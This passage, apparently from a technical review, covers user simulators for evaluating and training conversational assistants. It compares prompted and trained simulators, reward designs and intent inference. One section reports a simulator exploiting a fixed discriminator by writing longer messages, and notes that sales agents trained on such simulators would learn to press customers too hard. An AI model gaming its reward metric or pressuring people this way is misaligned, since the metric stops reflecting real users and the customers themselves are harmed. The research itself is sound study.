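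People noticed the difference, but few got angry. Reported frustration rose from 6% with the good assistant to 16% with the bad one, and satisfaction fell from 38% to 23%. People didn't leave much sooner, either. Tennenholtz and colleagues' figures for the same data show that people shopping for footwear averaged about 3.6 turns with each assistant. A simulator that always quits early with a bad assistant would therefore be unrealistic, as would one that never shows frustration.

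Meshi and colleagues tested three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which allowed it to quit if annoyed. The second also saw three similar real conversations at each turn. The third was trained on real shoppers' messages. In the main test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the good assistant, and all three simulators then talked to the bad one.

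The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from real shoppers who talked to the bad assistant. This distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For comparison, the first column gives the distance between two groups of people who talked to the good assistant.

| | People against people | Prompt only | With examples | Trained |
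|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.033 | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 |
| Number of words | 0.045 | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 |
| Statements of preference | 0.017 | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.095 | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 |
| Recommendations rejected | 0.029 | 0.115 | 0.028 | 0.088 |

The prompted simulator was furthest from people on all five measures. In *ConvApparel*, a shorter account for Google's research blog, Meshi and Goldman (2026) describe it as unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant. Its distance from people in statements of preference was only 0.250 with the good assistant, so it must have reacted to the change of assistant in a way that people didn't. This is probably because the bad assistant keeps asking pointless questions and a cooperative simulator keeps answering them.

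These distances are about level fidelity under a new condition, not about the size of the change. A simulator that was already close to people with the good assistant could score well here just by carrying on as before. There is some reason to suspect this of the trained simulator. A version trained on conversations with both assistants was further from people on 8 of the 11 measures in the full comparison, even though it had seen how people react to the bad assistant. If the simulator's success came from learning how people react, the extra conversations should have helped. (The paper's text credits the simulator with examples with the better results on the unfamiliar assistant, but its own figures put the trained one ahead on 8 of 11 measures.)

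Frustration is even harder to compare, because simulated shoppers have no feelings to report. A language model rated it from the transcripts, and its ratings exaggerated the difference between the two assistants. They also agreed only weakly with the frustration that real shoppers reported (rank correlation 0.17). Human readers' ratings agreed fairly well with the model's but were no closer to the shoppers' own reports (0.12). People evidently get frustrated without showing it in what they type, so a developer who makes simulated users complain whenever real users would be annoyed will get too many complaints.

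One bad assistant also covers only some of the ways an assistant can differ from the one in the training data. Tennenholtz and colleagues extended the experiment with ten more assistant styles and kept four of them out of the simulators' training. A conventionally trained simulator overreacted to an unfamiliar, extremely terse assistant. It wrote 25.4 words per turn, compared with 11.7 for people, and expressed negative feelings in 26.8% of conversations, compared with 11.9% for people.

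A version that first wrote down the user's current state at each turn, and was also given the assistant's instructions, came very close to people on both measures, at 11.8 words and 12.2%. Without the instructions, it still overreacted somewhat, at 14.1 words and 18.2%. A developer testing their own assistant has those instructions, but someone comparing rival products usually doesn't.

### Customers who don't buy

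*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, in which an AI sales agent talked to parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Unlike in ConvApparel, where the shoppers didn't spend any money, 793 of these conversations ended in a verified payment. At three points in each of 374 conversations, a Claude model received the parent's profile and the conversation so far, and wrote the parent's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).

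| Share of messages | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual non-buyers: resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Eventual non-buyers: considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Eventual non-buyers: deciding | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Eventual buyers: resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Eventual buyers: considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

On average, simulated messages were 0.40 steps too close to a purchase for people who never bought and 0.09 steps too close for people who did. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked, "How much?" Chen concludes that simulators reproduce buyers almost exactly but fail to reproduce customers who leave. A DeepSeek model in the same role gave nearly the same result.

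But even a perfect simulator would do worse on non-buyers by this method, because its input doesn't include who will buy. Suppose 100 parents have had the same conversation so far. Fifty now write "busy", and 5 of them eventually buy. The other fifty ask the price, and 25 of them buy. A perfect simulator writes "busy" half the time, but 64% of the eventual non-buyers and 17% of the eventual buyers wrote it. The simulator would therefore seem to resist too little when it plays non-buyers and too much when it plays buyers.

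Chen tried to correct the error by adding to the prompt that the parent might be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. The error for non-buyers then fell to +0.10, and the error for buyers became −0.19. A perfect simulator would also produce a small positive error for non-buyers and a negative one for buyers, so the instruction may have worked much better than Chen believes, though these results don't prove that the new prompt was accurate. Chen interprets them as the error moving from one group to the other, and concludes that prompting can't solve the problem.

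The original simulator did overstate customers' interest in buying. Even for buyers, its messages were closer to a purchase than the real ones, whereas an accurate simulator's would have been slightly further away.

The reactions to particular sales tactics are better evidence, because they don't depend on what happened later. After a neutral question from the agent, 3.5% of real messages and 4.7% of simulated ones showed the parent considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the shares were 45.3% and 75.2%. The simulator responds to the agent's behavior, but too strongly to a pitch. When the agent pressed for a decision, 18.9% of real parents resisted, compared with 10.7% of simulated ones. An agent trained on these simulated parents would learn to pitch and press more than real parents will tolerate.

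These figures come from one service in one country, and language models assigned all the labels. The study compares each simulated message with a real one, so it covers only moments when the parent was still answering and, despite its title, doesn't measure walking away.

### When the prompt decides how it ends

A prompt can prevent a simulated speaker from giving up its goal. Chen points out that τ-bench's simulated customer signals the end of a conversation only once it has satisfied its instruction. For example, the airline can refuse to change a flight, but neither the simulated customer nor the paid participants who provide the human baseline can decide that they no longer want the change.

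In a speaker model, the prompt sets the intent g once, but a real person's intent can change with every reply. After giving their date of birth for the third time, the dentist's patient may decide to phone the clinic instead. A simulated patient prompted with "You want to move your appointment to Thursday" will probably give the date a fourth time. The clinic's test then records a success in a case where a real patient would have phoned.

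Telling the simulator how the conversation should end creates the opposite problem. Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate it with a shop that sells two items. When recommended, the first is bought 80% of the time and the second 20%. In the old logs, the assistant recommended each item equally often, so half the customers bought something. A developer trains a simulator on these logs, with each customer labeled as a buyer or a non-buyer, and then simulates half of each. A new assistant that always recommends the better item would sell to 80% of real customers but only 50% of simulated ones, because the labels determine in advance who buys.

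The airline traveller labelled "frustrated" was an invented example of this problem, and an experiment shows how large it can be. When Tennenholtz and colleagues gave a trained simulator the label "ends frustrated", it became frustrated in 75% to 78% of conversations with each of the four unfamiliar assistants, while real people became frustrated in 8% to 13%. Someone comparing the assistants on these simulated users would learn almost nothing about which of them frustrate real people.

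Their alternative sets a starting mood and a rule for how the mood changes, such as losing patience when the assistant rambles or misunderstands. With an average rule, frustration ranged from 9.8% with an empathetic assistant to 16.6% with the terse one, slightly above the real figures. With a low-patience rule, frustration was still 9.8% with the empathetic assistant but rose to 38.6% with a dry, long-winded one. No group of impatient people took part, so nobody knows whether 38.6% is realistic. But the simulated customer can now end up satisfied or annoyed, depending on what the assistant does.

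The dentist's clinic could do something similar by stating how much the patient wants the appointment moved and how much trouble they will put up with. Permission to leave isn't enough by itself. The prompted shopper in ConvApparel had it, and its conversations still differed from people's more in length than in any other way. To set the patient's limit correctly, the clinic would need to know when real patients give up.

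## Does training on real users' messages close the gap?

Prompted simulators may sound like assistants because their makers trained them on assistants' answers. Models trained on users' messages instead sound much more like people, but they tend to be worse at following detailed instructions, and researchers have only partly fixed that.

### Flipping the dialogue

Naous and colleagues built the best-known model of this kind, UserLM-8B, from WildChat. They took 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, including one prompt template that turned up in 81,196 of them. The rest went through three steps:

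1. GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what each user wanted.
2. A program turned each conversation into a series of exercises. In the first, the model gets only the summary and has to produce the user's opening message. In the next, it also gets the conversation so far and has to produce the user's second message, and so on. In the last, it has to produce a special marker that means the user has left.
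3. Training adjusted the model's weights to make the real messages and the real endings more probable.

Naous and colleagues call this method "flipping the dialogue", because chat models normally learn the assistant's side.

They started from a base model, which had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. When they started from the assistant version of the same model instead, the trained model shared more words with the summary (8.9% against 2.7%), and an AI detector called Pangram rated its messages as less human (57% against 80%). About a million exercises evidently weren't enough to erase the assistant's habits. This comparison tests the effect of assistant training more directly than anything in the studies of simulated customers.

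The main measure of success was perplexity on messages the model hadn't seen. For N words or pieces of words x₁ to x_N, it is

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ))

On PRISM, with the summary supplied, the results were:

| Model | Perplexity on users' messages |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base model | 40.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 36.29 |
| USP-8B, an earlier trained user model | 30.16 |
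| Llama 3.2 1B, assistant | 20.80 |
| UserLM-1B | 10.33 |
| UserLM-8B | 7.42 |

On average, UserLM-8B gave each piece of a real message nearly three times the probability that the best of the other models did. These factors multiply, so for a message of ten pieces, the typical difference is a factor of about 30,000.

UserLM-8B's own messages also resembled real ones more closely than those of a prompted GPT-4o:

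| | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words shared with the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pangram's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy in predicting when the user leaves (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |

The F1 score combines the share of real endings that the model predicted with the share of its predicted endings that were right, and 100 is perfect. GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation. UserLM-8B had learned to end conversations, but it was far from perfect at predicting when users would.

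### More realistic, or only more difficult?

Naous and colleagues then tested how the new simulator affects an assistant's score. Their 65 tasks were maths word problems and short Python programs, and each simulator played the user ten times per task. The assistant, always GPT-4o, scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate, but no real users attempted these tasks, so we don't know the right figure.

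The results for the two kinds of task look very different:

| | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8B as user |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: information the user conveyed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Maths: assistant's success | 85% | 46% |
| Programming: information the user conveyed | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Programming: assistant's success | 70% | 63% |

All the information in the maths problems was necessary, and UserLM-8B left out nearly a quarter of it. No assistant can reliably solve a problem with a number missing. Judging from the averages, maths problems accounted for about a third of the tasks and roughly 12 of the 17 points by which the score fell. Real people leave things out too, but someone who wants a maths problem solved can paste in the whole problem.

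In programming, the two simulators conveyed about the same amount of information, and the assistant's success differed by only 7 points. Some of that difference may reflect realistic variety in wording. But UserLM-8B also added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as a particular function name or a ban on built-in functions, in 44% of all its conversations, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Real users have such requirements too, but an assistant that tried to meet the added ones could easily give a worse answer to the original problem.

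Naous and colleagues also restricted UserLM-8B in this experiment. They discarded any message of more than 25 words, because longer ones tended to reveal the whole problem, and they blocked the marker that ends the conversation. So the simulator revealed its task gradually partly because of the word limit. The fall from 74.6% to 57.4% is good evidence that the choice of simulator matters, but weak evidence that the lower score is closer to the truth.

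In *AutoSim*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) had the human baseline that was missing here. They studied conversational search, in which people ask a series of questions and the system finds passages that answer them. Real users wrote 12.8 words per message, while a prompted simulator wrote 37.5. A discriminator could tell real messages from simulated ones with every prompt they tried. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random real message above a random simulated one, never fell below 0.85. They then trained a small model on real messages, had it write several versions of each new message, and trained it further on the versions that a discriminator rated most human. After four rounds, the AUC was 0.45, about the same as guessing.

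The training also made the search results more realistic. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the quality of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, on turns where real users' messages found few relevant passages. The prompted simulator's results were better than real users' by 0.136, and those of a simulator prompted to be terse were better by 0.087. The trained simulator's results were better by only 0.014, which is not clearly different from zero.

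Part of the 0.136 is probably regression to the mean. The comparison uses turns on which one group of real users did badly, and other real users would probably have done somewhat better on them. But all the simulators faced the same turns, so this can't explain why the trained one came so much closer. In this setting, some of the extra difficulty a trained simulator creates for a system seems realistic.

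### Why UserLM-8B makes a poor airline customer

In the τ-bench comparison by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below many prompted models, including GPT-4o at 71.2. It scored higher than GPT-4o for its reactions to errors (80.0 against 72.4) but much lower for how it gave information (50.8 against 84.4). It included 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, while people included 2.6. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1.0% for people, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

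This seems to contradict another result from Naous and colleagues, that UserLM-8B stuck to its intent 95% of the time and GPT-4o only 71%, but their test measured how well a model resists distraction. The user asks who sang a certain song, but the assistant doesn't know and suggests talking about unusual instruments instead. UserLM-8B was better at insisting on the song. A τ-bench customer instead has to convey a booking, a change and a fallback plan, and bring up the fallback only if the airline refuses the change.

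UserLM-8B was not trained to carry out detailed instructions, because every intent in its training was a general summary. It learned to make up details, such as the employer in a cover letter, but a simulated customer whose instruction contains a booking number needs to repeat that number and invent nothing. This kind of training mainly teaches a model to sound natural, which is a different ability from carrying out a detailed instruction.

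That doesn't explain everything, because UserLM-8B's communication style in τ-bench was no closer to people's than GPT-4o's (30.8 against 31.5). Its natural style apparently didn't carry over to a new setting, perhaps because people write differently to an airline than they do when asking a chatbot for an essay. The unfamiliar instructions may also have made its messages less natural. In realsim, which used short scenarios drawn from chat logs, the same model came closest to real users on most dimensions.

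A model trained on another kind of human writing did even worse. *HumanLM* (2026) presents a simulator that learned to match people's underlying states, such as their goals and opinions, as well as their words. In one test, 111 people wrote replies to Reddit posts and compared them with replies from three models. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two. But when Zhou and colleagues had a version of HumanLM play τ-bench customers, it scored 46.9 on the index.

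### Rewarding both abilities

Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 to stay on task and sound natural at once. They first trained a model on real users' messages, much as Naous and colleagues had done. They then had it hold conversations with an assistant and scored each one:

Reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

- Coverage is the share of the user's sub-goals that the messages express, according to a language model.
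- Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator considers the user's messages more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise.
- Termination is +0.2 if the simulated user leaves after expressing every sub-goal, −0.2 if it leaves too early, and 0 if it never leaves.
- Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's lines. Otherwise it is 1.

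The simulator produced eight conversations for each intent, and training made the better ones more probable. The simulator would soon have learned to exploit any weakness in a fixed discriminator, so Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on a mixture of real and newly simulated conversations. They gave it only the users' messages and the intent. Including the assistant's replies made the task too easy, because the real and simulated users had talked to different assistants.

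Gul and colleagues compared simulators by counting valid conversations. A conversation was valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the sub-goals and was classified as real by at least one of three detectors.

| Speaker | Sub-goals covered | Looks real to at least one detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
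| SFTUser-14B, also trained on WildChat | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before the rewards | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

In the first three rows, the prompted model covers more of its task but rarely looks real, while the earlier trained models look real much more often but leave out more than a third of what they should convey. UserLM-2.0 does better on both measures.

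Even so, the rewards don't seem to have made UserLM-2.0's messages more natural. The strictest of the three detectors is a discriminator, strict because it is trained separately for each simulator. It gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of being real of 25.3% before the rewards and 9.4% afterwards, compared with 96.4% for real conversations. Scores from a discriminator trained on all the simulators together also fell, from 50.7% to 36.1%. Only Pangram's scores rose, from 50.7% to 59.2%. The gain in valid conversations therefore came mostly from covering the task and ending properly.

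Even before it was trained with rewards, UserLM-2.0 had twice as many valid conversations as UserLM-8B, though the two had been trained in nearly the same way up to that point. UserLM-2.0 probably had an advantage in this test, because the same model, with the same prompt, wrote the summaries for both its training and the test.

Real conversations scored below 100% partly because the quality check rejected 12% of them, presumably including some in which people really did send the same message twice. A simulator that scored 100% would therefore pass the check more often than real users do.

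### Complicated tasks

UserLM-2.0 did much worse when it had more to convey:

| Valid conversations, by number of sub-goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 35% | 11% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| SFTUser-14B | 56% | 33% | 9% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 91% | 74% | 50% | 32% | 37% | 24% | 13% |
| Real users | 88% | 90% | 76% | 68% | 82% | 79% | 82% |

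UserLM-2.0 matched real users by this measure with one sub-goal, but with seven, only about one conversation in eight was valid. Its coverage fell to 79% and its naturalness to 53%.

The small rise at five sub-goals is probably a side effect of the 80% threshold. A user with four sub-goals has to express all of them to reach it, because three is only 75%, but a user with five can leave one out. Real users' results also rise at five.

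A customer who wants to change a booking and has a fallback plan would be somewhere in the middle of this table. But Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 only on chatbot conversations, with one assistant, so we can't infer from its results how well it would play that customer.

### Rewards that made things worse

Gul and colleagues also tried other ways of rewarding naturalness. One used a discriminator that they trained once and never updated. The others used a language model as a judge, which either rated each conversation from 1 to 5 or compared a simulated conversation with a real one and picked the more natural.

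| Training after imitation of real messages | Looks real to at least one detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| Rewards without naturalness | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Model judge, picks one of two | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Model judge, rates from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Training with the fixed discriminator or either judge as the naturalness reward produced less natural simulators than training with no naturalness reward. Within 75 steps, the simulator had learned to write much longer messages in fewer turns, which the fixed discriminator accepted. A model judge has a similar weakness, because the simulator learns to write messages that the judge rates as natural instead of messages like those of real users.

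The comparison is a little unfair to the alternatives, since two of the three detectors are the same kind of classifier as the retrained discriminator. The third, Pangram, is a different kind, but it gives the same ranking, with 59.2% for the retrained discriminator and at most 23.1% for the others. The judge was also a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and a stronger one might do better.

The termination reward is worth at most 0.2 points, compared with 1 point each for coverage and naturalness, but it had a large effect. Without it, the share of conversations that the simulator ended fell from 82.8% to 32.6%, and the share of valid conversations fell to 18.1%.

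### An imperfect simulator can still be useful

SFTUser-14B, a simulated user, produced a valid conversation only 14.1% of the time, but it helped train a better assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. Then 283 people talked to the assistants and said which they preferred.

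People preferred the copy trained with a prompted simulator to the original assistant in 50.6% of comparisons, so the training made no difference that they noticed. They preferred the copy trained with SFTUser in 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% of comparisons with the other copy. These gains are modest, but they reflect real people's preferences and don't depend on a definition of what sounds natural. On a separate benchmark scored by language models, larger versions of SFTUser trained better assistants, while larger prompted simulators brought no clear gain.

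On that benchmark, SFTUser's advantage over the prompted simulator was largest in creative writing and role play. The two did not differ significantly in maths or coding, where Suh and colleagues suggest that success depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem.

How closely a simulated user must follow its intent depends on what the simulator is for. When it is used to train an assistant, a simulated user can leave out half of a cover letter's requirements and still give the assistant realistic practice. In τ-bench, a similar omission can make the agent fail a task it could have done.

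### Training for moves and outcomes

Imitating messages is only one possible target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, separate what a message does in the conversation from how the user words it. They call the first an intent, but it is a move in the conversation, not what the person wants from it. There are six moves: starting a new task, amending the current one, supplying information, correcting the assistant, setting its role or tone, and accepting its answer. With z for the move and h for the history, the probability of the next message is

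P(u | h) = Σ_z P(z | h) · P(u | h, z)

The simulator, UserIDA, learned the last factor from 444,635 messages in a collection of English chats. When given a move, it produced a message that matched it 86.6% of the time. When prompted with the same instruction and some examples, GPT-4o did so 77.3% of the time and UserLM-8B 44.9%.

Wang and colleagues found that rewarding messages only for resembling the real one brought them closer to it in meaning but lowered accuracy on the move from 82.0% to 80.7%. A message can share most of its words with a real complaint and still accept the assistant's answer. They therefore scored every message that made the wrong move below all those that made the right one. The same language model labelled the training data, supplied this reward and graded the results, and it agreed with human experts about 88% of the time. Some of UserIDA's accuracy may therefore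 come from reproducing that model's mistakes.

A developer can use such a simulator to test how an assistant responds to a correction at any point in a conversation. The probability that a real user would make that correction is P(z | h), the other factor in the formula. But whoever runs UserIDA chooses when the simulator makes a correction, so even convincing pushback is no evidence of when real users push back. A separate model predicted the real user's next move 71.4% of the time from only the conversation so far and a profile of the user.

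*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how conversations end. It used real conversations between customers and businesses on a mobile app, where success meant that the customer left their contact details. A language model rated the customer's interest at every turn. After training on customers' messages, the simulator talked to the business's own assistant and was rewarded for ending with the same level of interest as the real customer and for getting there by a similar path, even if at a different pace.

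| Simulated customer | Left contact details | Judges correctly picked the real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on messages only | 12.2% | 61.8% |
| With the rewards | 50.5% | 49.5% |

Real customers left their details 51.2% of the time, and judges who guessed would be right half the time. The simulated customers in the first row were fairly hard to distinguish from real ones, but they left their details less than a quarter as often. Prompted models were also far off, in both directions. Customers simulated by Claude 4.5 Sonnet left their details 5.8% of the time, and those simulated by Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a ByteDance model, did so 79.7% of the time.

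TRACER also correctly predicted what 79% of individual customers did. That is surprisingly high for a prediction from a profile and the assistant's first message. The profiles include personality and initial interest, so they may contain hints about the outcome, which would be worth checking. The real rate of 51.2% also seems to reflect how Chen and colleagues balanced the test set, so a business couldn't use the simulator to forecast its sales.

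The rewards compare the simulator with customers who talked to one assistant, and customers might behave differently with another. Chen and colleagues partly checked this by having people play customers with seven assistants. The assistants' ranking by success was almost the same with these people as with TRACER (rank correlation 0.955). But the people were acting and had no reason of their own to give or withhold a phone number.

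### Whose messages are in the logs

A model that learns perfectly from a log learns the average of the people in it, weighted by how much each of them wrote. Someone with five hundred conversations counts about five hundred times as much as someone with one, and people who never used the service aren't represented. These weights can be quite uneven. Gul and colleagues removed every WildChat conversation that mentioned four characters from one video game, because a single prolific user kept writing about them.

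Filtering further changes how much each group of users counts in the training data. Both UserLM models learned only from English conversations, and UserLM-2.0 only from those in which the user sent more than one message. WildChat doesn't record age or dialect, so a developer can't easily find out how many of the remaining users were over 70 or spoke AAVE.

Low perplexity on such data is weak evidence of how well a model predicts people who are missing from it, and a naturalness reward can make a simulator worse at imitating them. The discriminator learns to recognise messages that are more common among simulated users than among logged ones. If the simulator writes as an older person with no experience of chatbots would, and the log contains hardly anyone like that, the discriminator will probably classify the message as fake, and training will then make the simulator produce fewer messages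 like it.

A developer also can't ask UserLM-8B to simulate a different kind of person, because, as *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) points out, it takes a task but no description of the user. Naous and colleagues see UserLM-8B as a starting point for more specialised models, which they hope will need less data because the general model has already learned how users write. TRACER was trained on only 8,040 conversations, which gives some reason for optimism about how much data is needed, though all of them came from the setting it was meant to simulate.

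The dentist's clinic might therefore benefit more from a few thousand messages from its own patients than from another million from WildChat. Those messages would have to include some from patients who now prefer to phone. The clinic would also need to keep the model from repeating what patients wrote about their health, since Gul and colleagues warn that models trained on users' messages can reproduce private information.

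## What happens to intent inference when the model of the speaker is wrong?

The dentist's clinic can also run a speaker model in reverse, to estimate what a patient wants from what the patient wrote. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an intent g after an utterance u:

P(g | u) ∝ P(u | g) · P(g)

P(g), the prior, is how common the intent is before anyone has said anything. The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one intent by the formula for another removes the scaling:

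P(g₁ | u) / P(g₂ | u) = [P(u | g₁) / P(u | g₂)] · [P(g₁) / P(g₂)]

The left side is the odds of g₁ against g₂. The first ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the words favour one intent over the other. A system with a speaker model uses the model's probability Q(u | g) in place of the true P(u | g). In logarithms the products become sums, and the error in the log-odds is the model's log likelihood ratio minus the true one:

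Error = log [Q(u | g₁) / Q(u | g₂)] − log [P(u | g₁) / P(u | g₂)]

A wrong speaker model can add a new error with every message, whereas a wrong prior adds error only once per conversation.

### "It's cold in here"

Suppose someone says "It's cold in here" to a home assistant that can close the windows. The person either wants the windows closed or is making small talk, and we assume for illustration that both intentions are equally common.

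| | Says it if they want the window closed | Says it if making small talk | Probability that they want the window closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Model that expects explicit requests | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The model expects nearly everyone who wants the window closed to ask directly, so it assigns little probability to a hint. It correctly predicts how often people make the same remark as small talk, and its estimate of how often they make it as a request is only 13 percentage points too low. But that error reduces the likelihood ratio of request to small talk from 1.5 to 0.2. The assistant therefore underestimates the odds that the speaker wants the window closed by a factor of 7.5, and leaves it open.

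If the person drops three independent hints like this one, the ratios multiply. The true odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1 in favour of closing the window, while the model's odds are 125 to 1 against. Real hints are seldom independent, because someone who hints once will probably hint again. A model that accounts for the earlier messages may give the second hint a higher probability than the first, and the error would then grow more slowly.

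Such confidence is hard to undo. Suppose the assistant asks about the window and gets a reply that is 18 times as likely from someone who wants it closed. After one hint, that reply brings the model's odds to 3.6 to 1 in favour of the speaker wanting it closed, but after three hints the odds are still about 7 to 1 against.

### Errors that cancel

The model's error under a single intent g is e(g) = log Q(u | g) − log P(u | g). The error in the log-odds of g₁ against g₂ is e(g₁) − e(g₂), so an error that is the same under every intent cancels.

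For example, someone might type "its cold in here" without the apostrophe. If the model's probability for this spelling is 50 times too low whatever the person wants, both probabilities shrink by the same factor and the answer is still 0.60. So a model that rarely misspells words or never writes in a certain dialect can still interpret people who do.

The penalty may depend on the intent, though. A model might treat careful wording as typical of requests and casual wording as typical of small talk. If it underestimates the probability of the misspelling by a factor of 50 in requests but only 10 in small talk, the probability that the person wants the window closed drops from 0.60 to 0.23. If someone always writes informally, the model would then treat every message as slight evidence for the intents it associates with informal writing. This is only a derivation. The studies of dialect counted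 grammatical features or failed tasks, so they don't show whether a model's penalty for a dialect changes with the intent.

For errors to cancel, the system must also do nothing except compare intents. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a program that plays 20 Questions and drops a candidate if the model assigns a probability of 0.2 or less to any of the player's answers given that candidate. If the player is thinking of a tomato and answers "yes" to "Is it a vegetable?", but the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.15, the program drops the tomato and no later answer can bring it back. Players in that game can only answer yes or no. In free text, every sentence is improbable, so a fixed cutoff would penalise unusual wording under all intents at once.

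Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good inference either. It measures how well a model predicts people's words given the intent they had, but inference also depends on the probability of those words under intents they didn't have. Naous and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Giving UserLM-8B a summary of the user's intent halved its perplexity on real messages, so the summary about doubled the probability of each piece of a message. Over ten pieces, that is evidence of roughly 1,000 to 1 for the right summary over no summary. This is encouraging, although the summaries may have contained topic words taken from the messages. It is also easier to distinguish the right summary from no summary than to distinguish two similar intents, such as moving an appointment and cancelling it.

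### Completeness, technical terms and giving up

The same calculation works for other known differences between simulated and real speakers. In each row of the table, two intents are equally common, and the model is wrong only about the intent in the third column.

| The model assumes that people | The assistant observes | Possible intent | Probability of the observation given this intent, people → model | Given the alternative | Probability of this intent, people → model |
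|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State their wishes at once | A request for a restaurant that doesn't mention quiet | Wants somewhere quiet, as opposed to not caring | 44% → 23–30% | 100% | 31% → 19–23% |
| Know the technical term | The query "mad cow disease britain" | Wants the symptoms in humans, as opposed to news about cattle | 10% → 4% | 10% | 50% → 29% |
| Hardly ever give up | The customer stops replying | Still wants the appointment moved, as opposed to being satisfied | 20% → 1% | 90% | 18% → 1% |

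Only the first row uses measured figures, taken from Gul and colleagues' results on how much first messages leave out. Even in that row, the last column is derived, because nobody observed an assistant making this inference. The 44% also covers only conversations that continued. If the figures are about right, front-loading causes a fairly modest error for any single detail, but a request can leave out several details, and the assistant would underestimate each of them.

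The other two rows are invented, but they are based on habits that researchers have measured. About a third of simulated search queries contained a concept from the answer, and GPT-4o almost never ended a conversation. The calculation depends on how these habits vary with what the person wants, which researchers haven't measured. If the third row is roughly right, an assistant would count almost every customer who gave up as satisfied.

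If simulated users instead praise too much, thanking the assistant whether or not they got what they wanted, then thanks are equally likely in both cases. The model therefore can't use a real person's thanks to infer whether they got what they wanted, even though those thanks may be quite informative because real people give them so rarely.

### Instructions in a maze

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete system built on this principle. The setting is a computer game in which a person and a robot go through a maze of locked doors to reach one of four gems. The person can ask for help, for instance with "Can you pass me the blue key?" To infer which gem the pair is after, the system plans a route to each gem and picks out the steps where the robot could help. GPT-3 then gives the probability of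 the person's words given those steps, and the system multiplies this by the probability of the moves it has seen. Its estimates correlated at 0.96 with those of people who watched the same games.

The next version, CLIPS, acts on its estimate instead of only observing. It is the work of Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. CLIPS doesn't have the language model imagine everything that a person with a certain goal might say. It splits the problem in two:

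P(u | plan) = Σ_c P(u | c) · P(c | plan)

Here c is a command, such as to hand over a red key. An ordinary program generates the possible commands by choosing up to three useful actions from the plan, and the language model only estimates how likely someone is to word a given command the way the speaker did. The robot then does whatever has the lowest expected cost, given how probable each goal is.

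This design handles underspecified requests well. The program assumes that people mention some of what they need, so not mentioning a second key is only weak evidence that they don't need it. In one test problem, the person asked for a single red key but needed two, and CLIPS fetched both. However, the design cannot represent hints, because it treats every utterance as the wording of some command. It would have to interpret "This door's locked again" as an oddly worded request.

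CLIPS faced 30 problems in the maze, and 100 people judged 15 each:

| | Average probability given to the right gem | Share of the chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| CLIPS, moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4V, asked directly | 0.29 | 0.39 |

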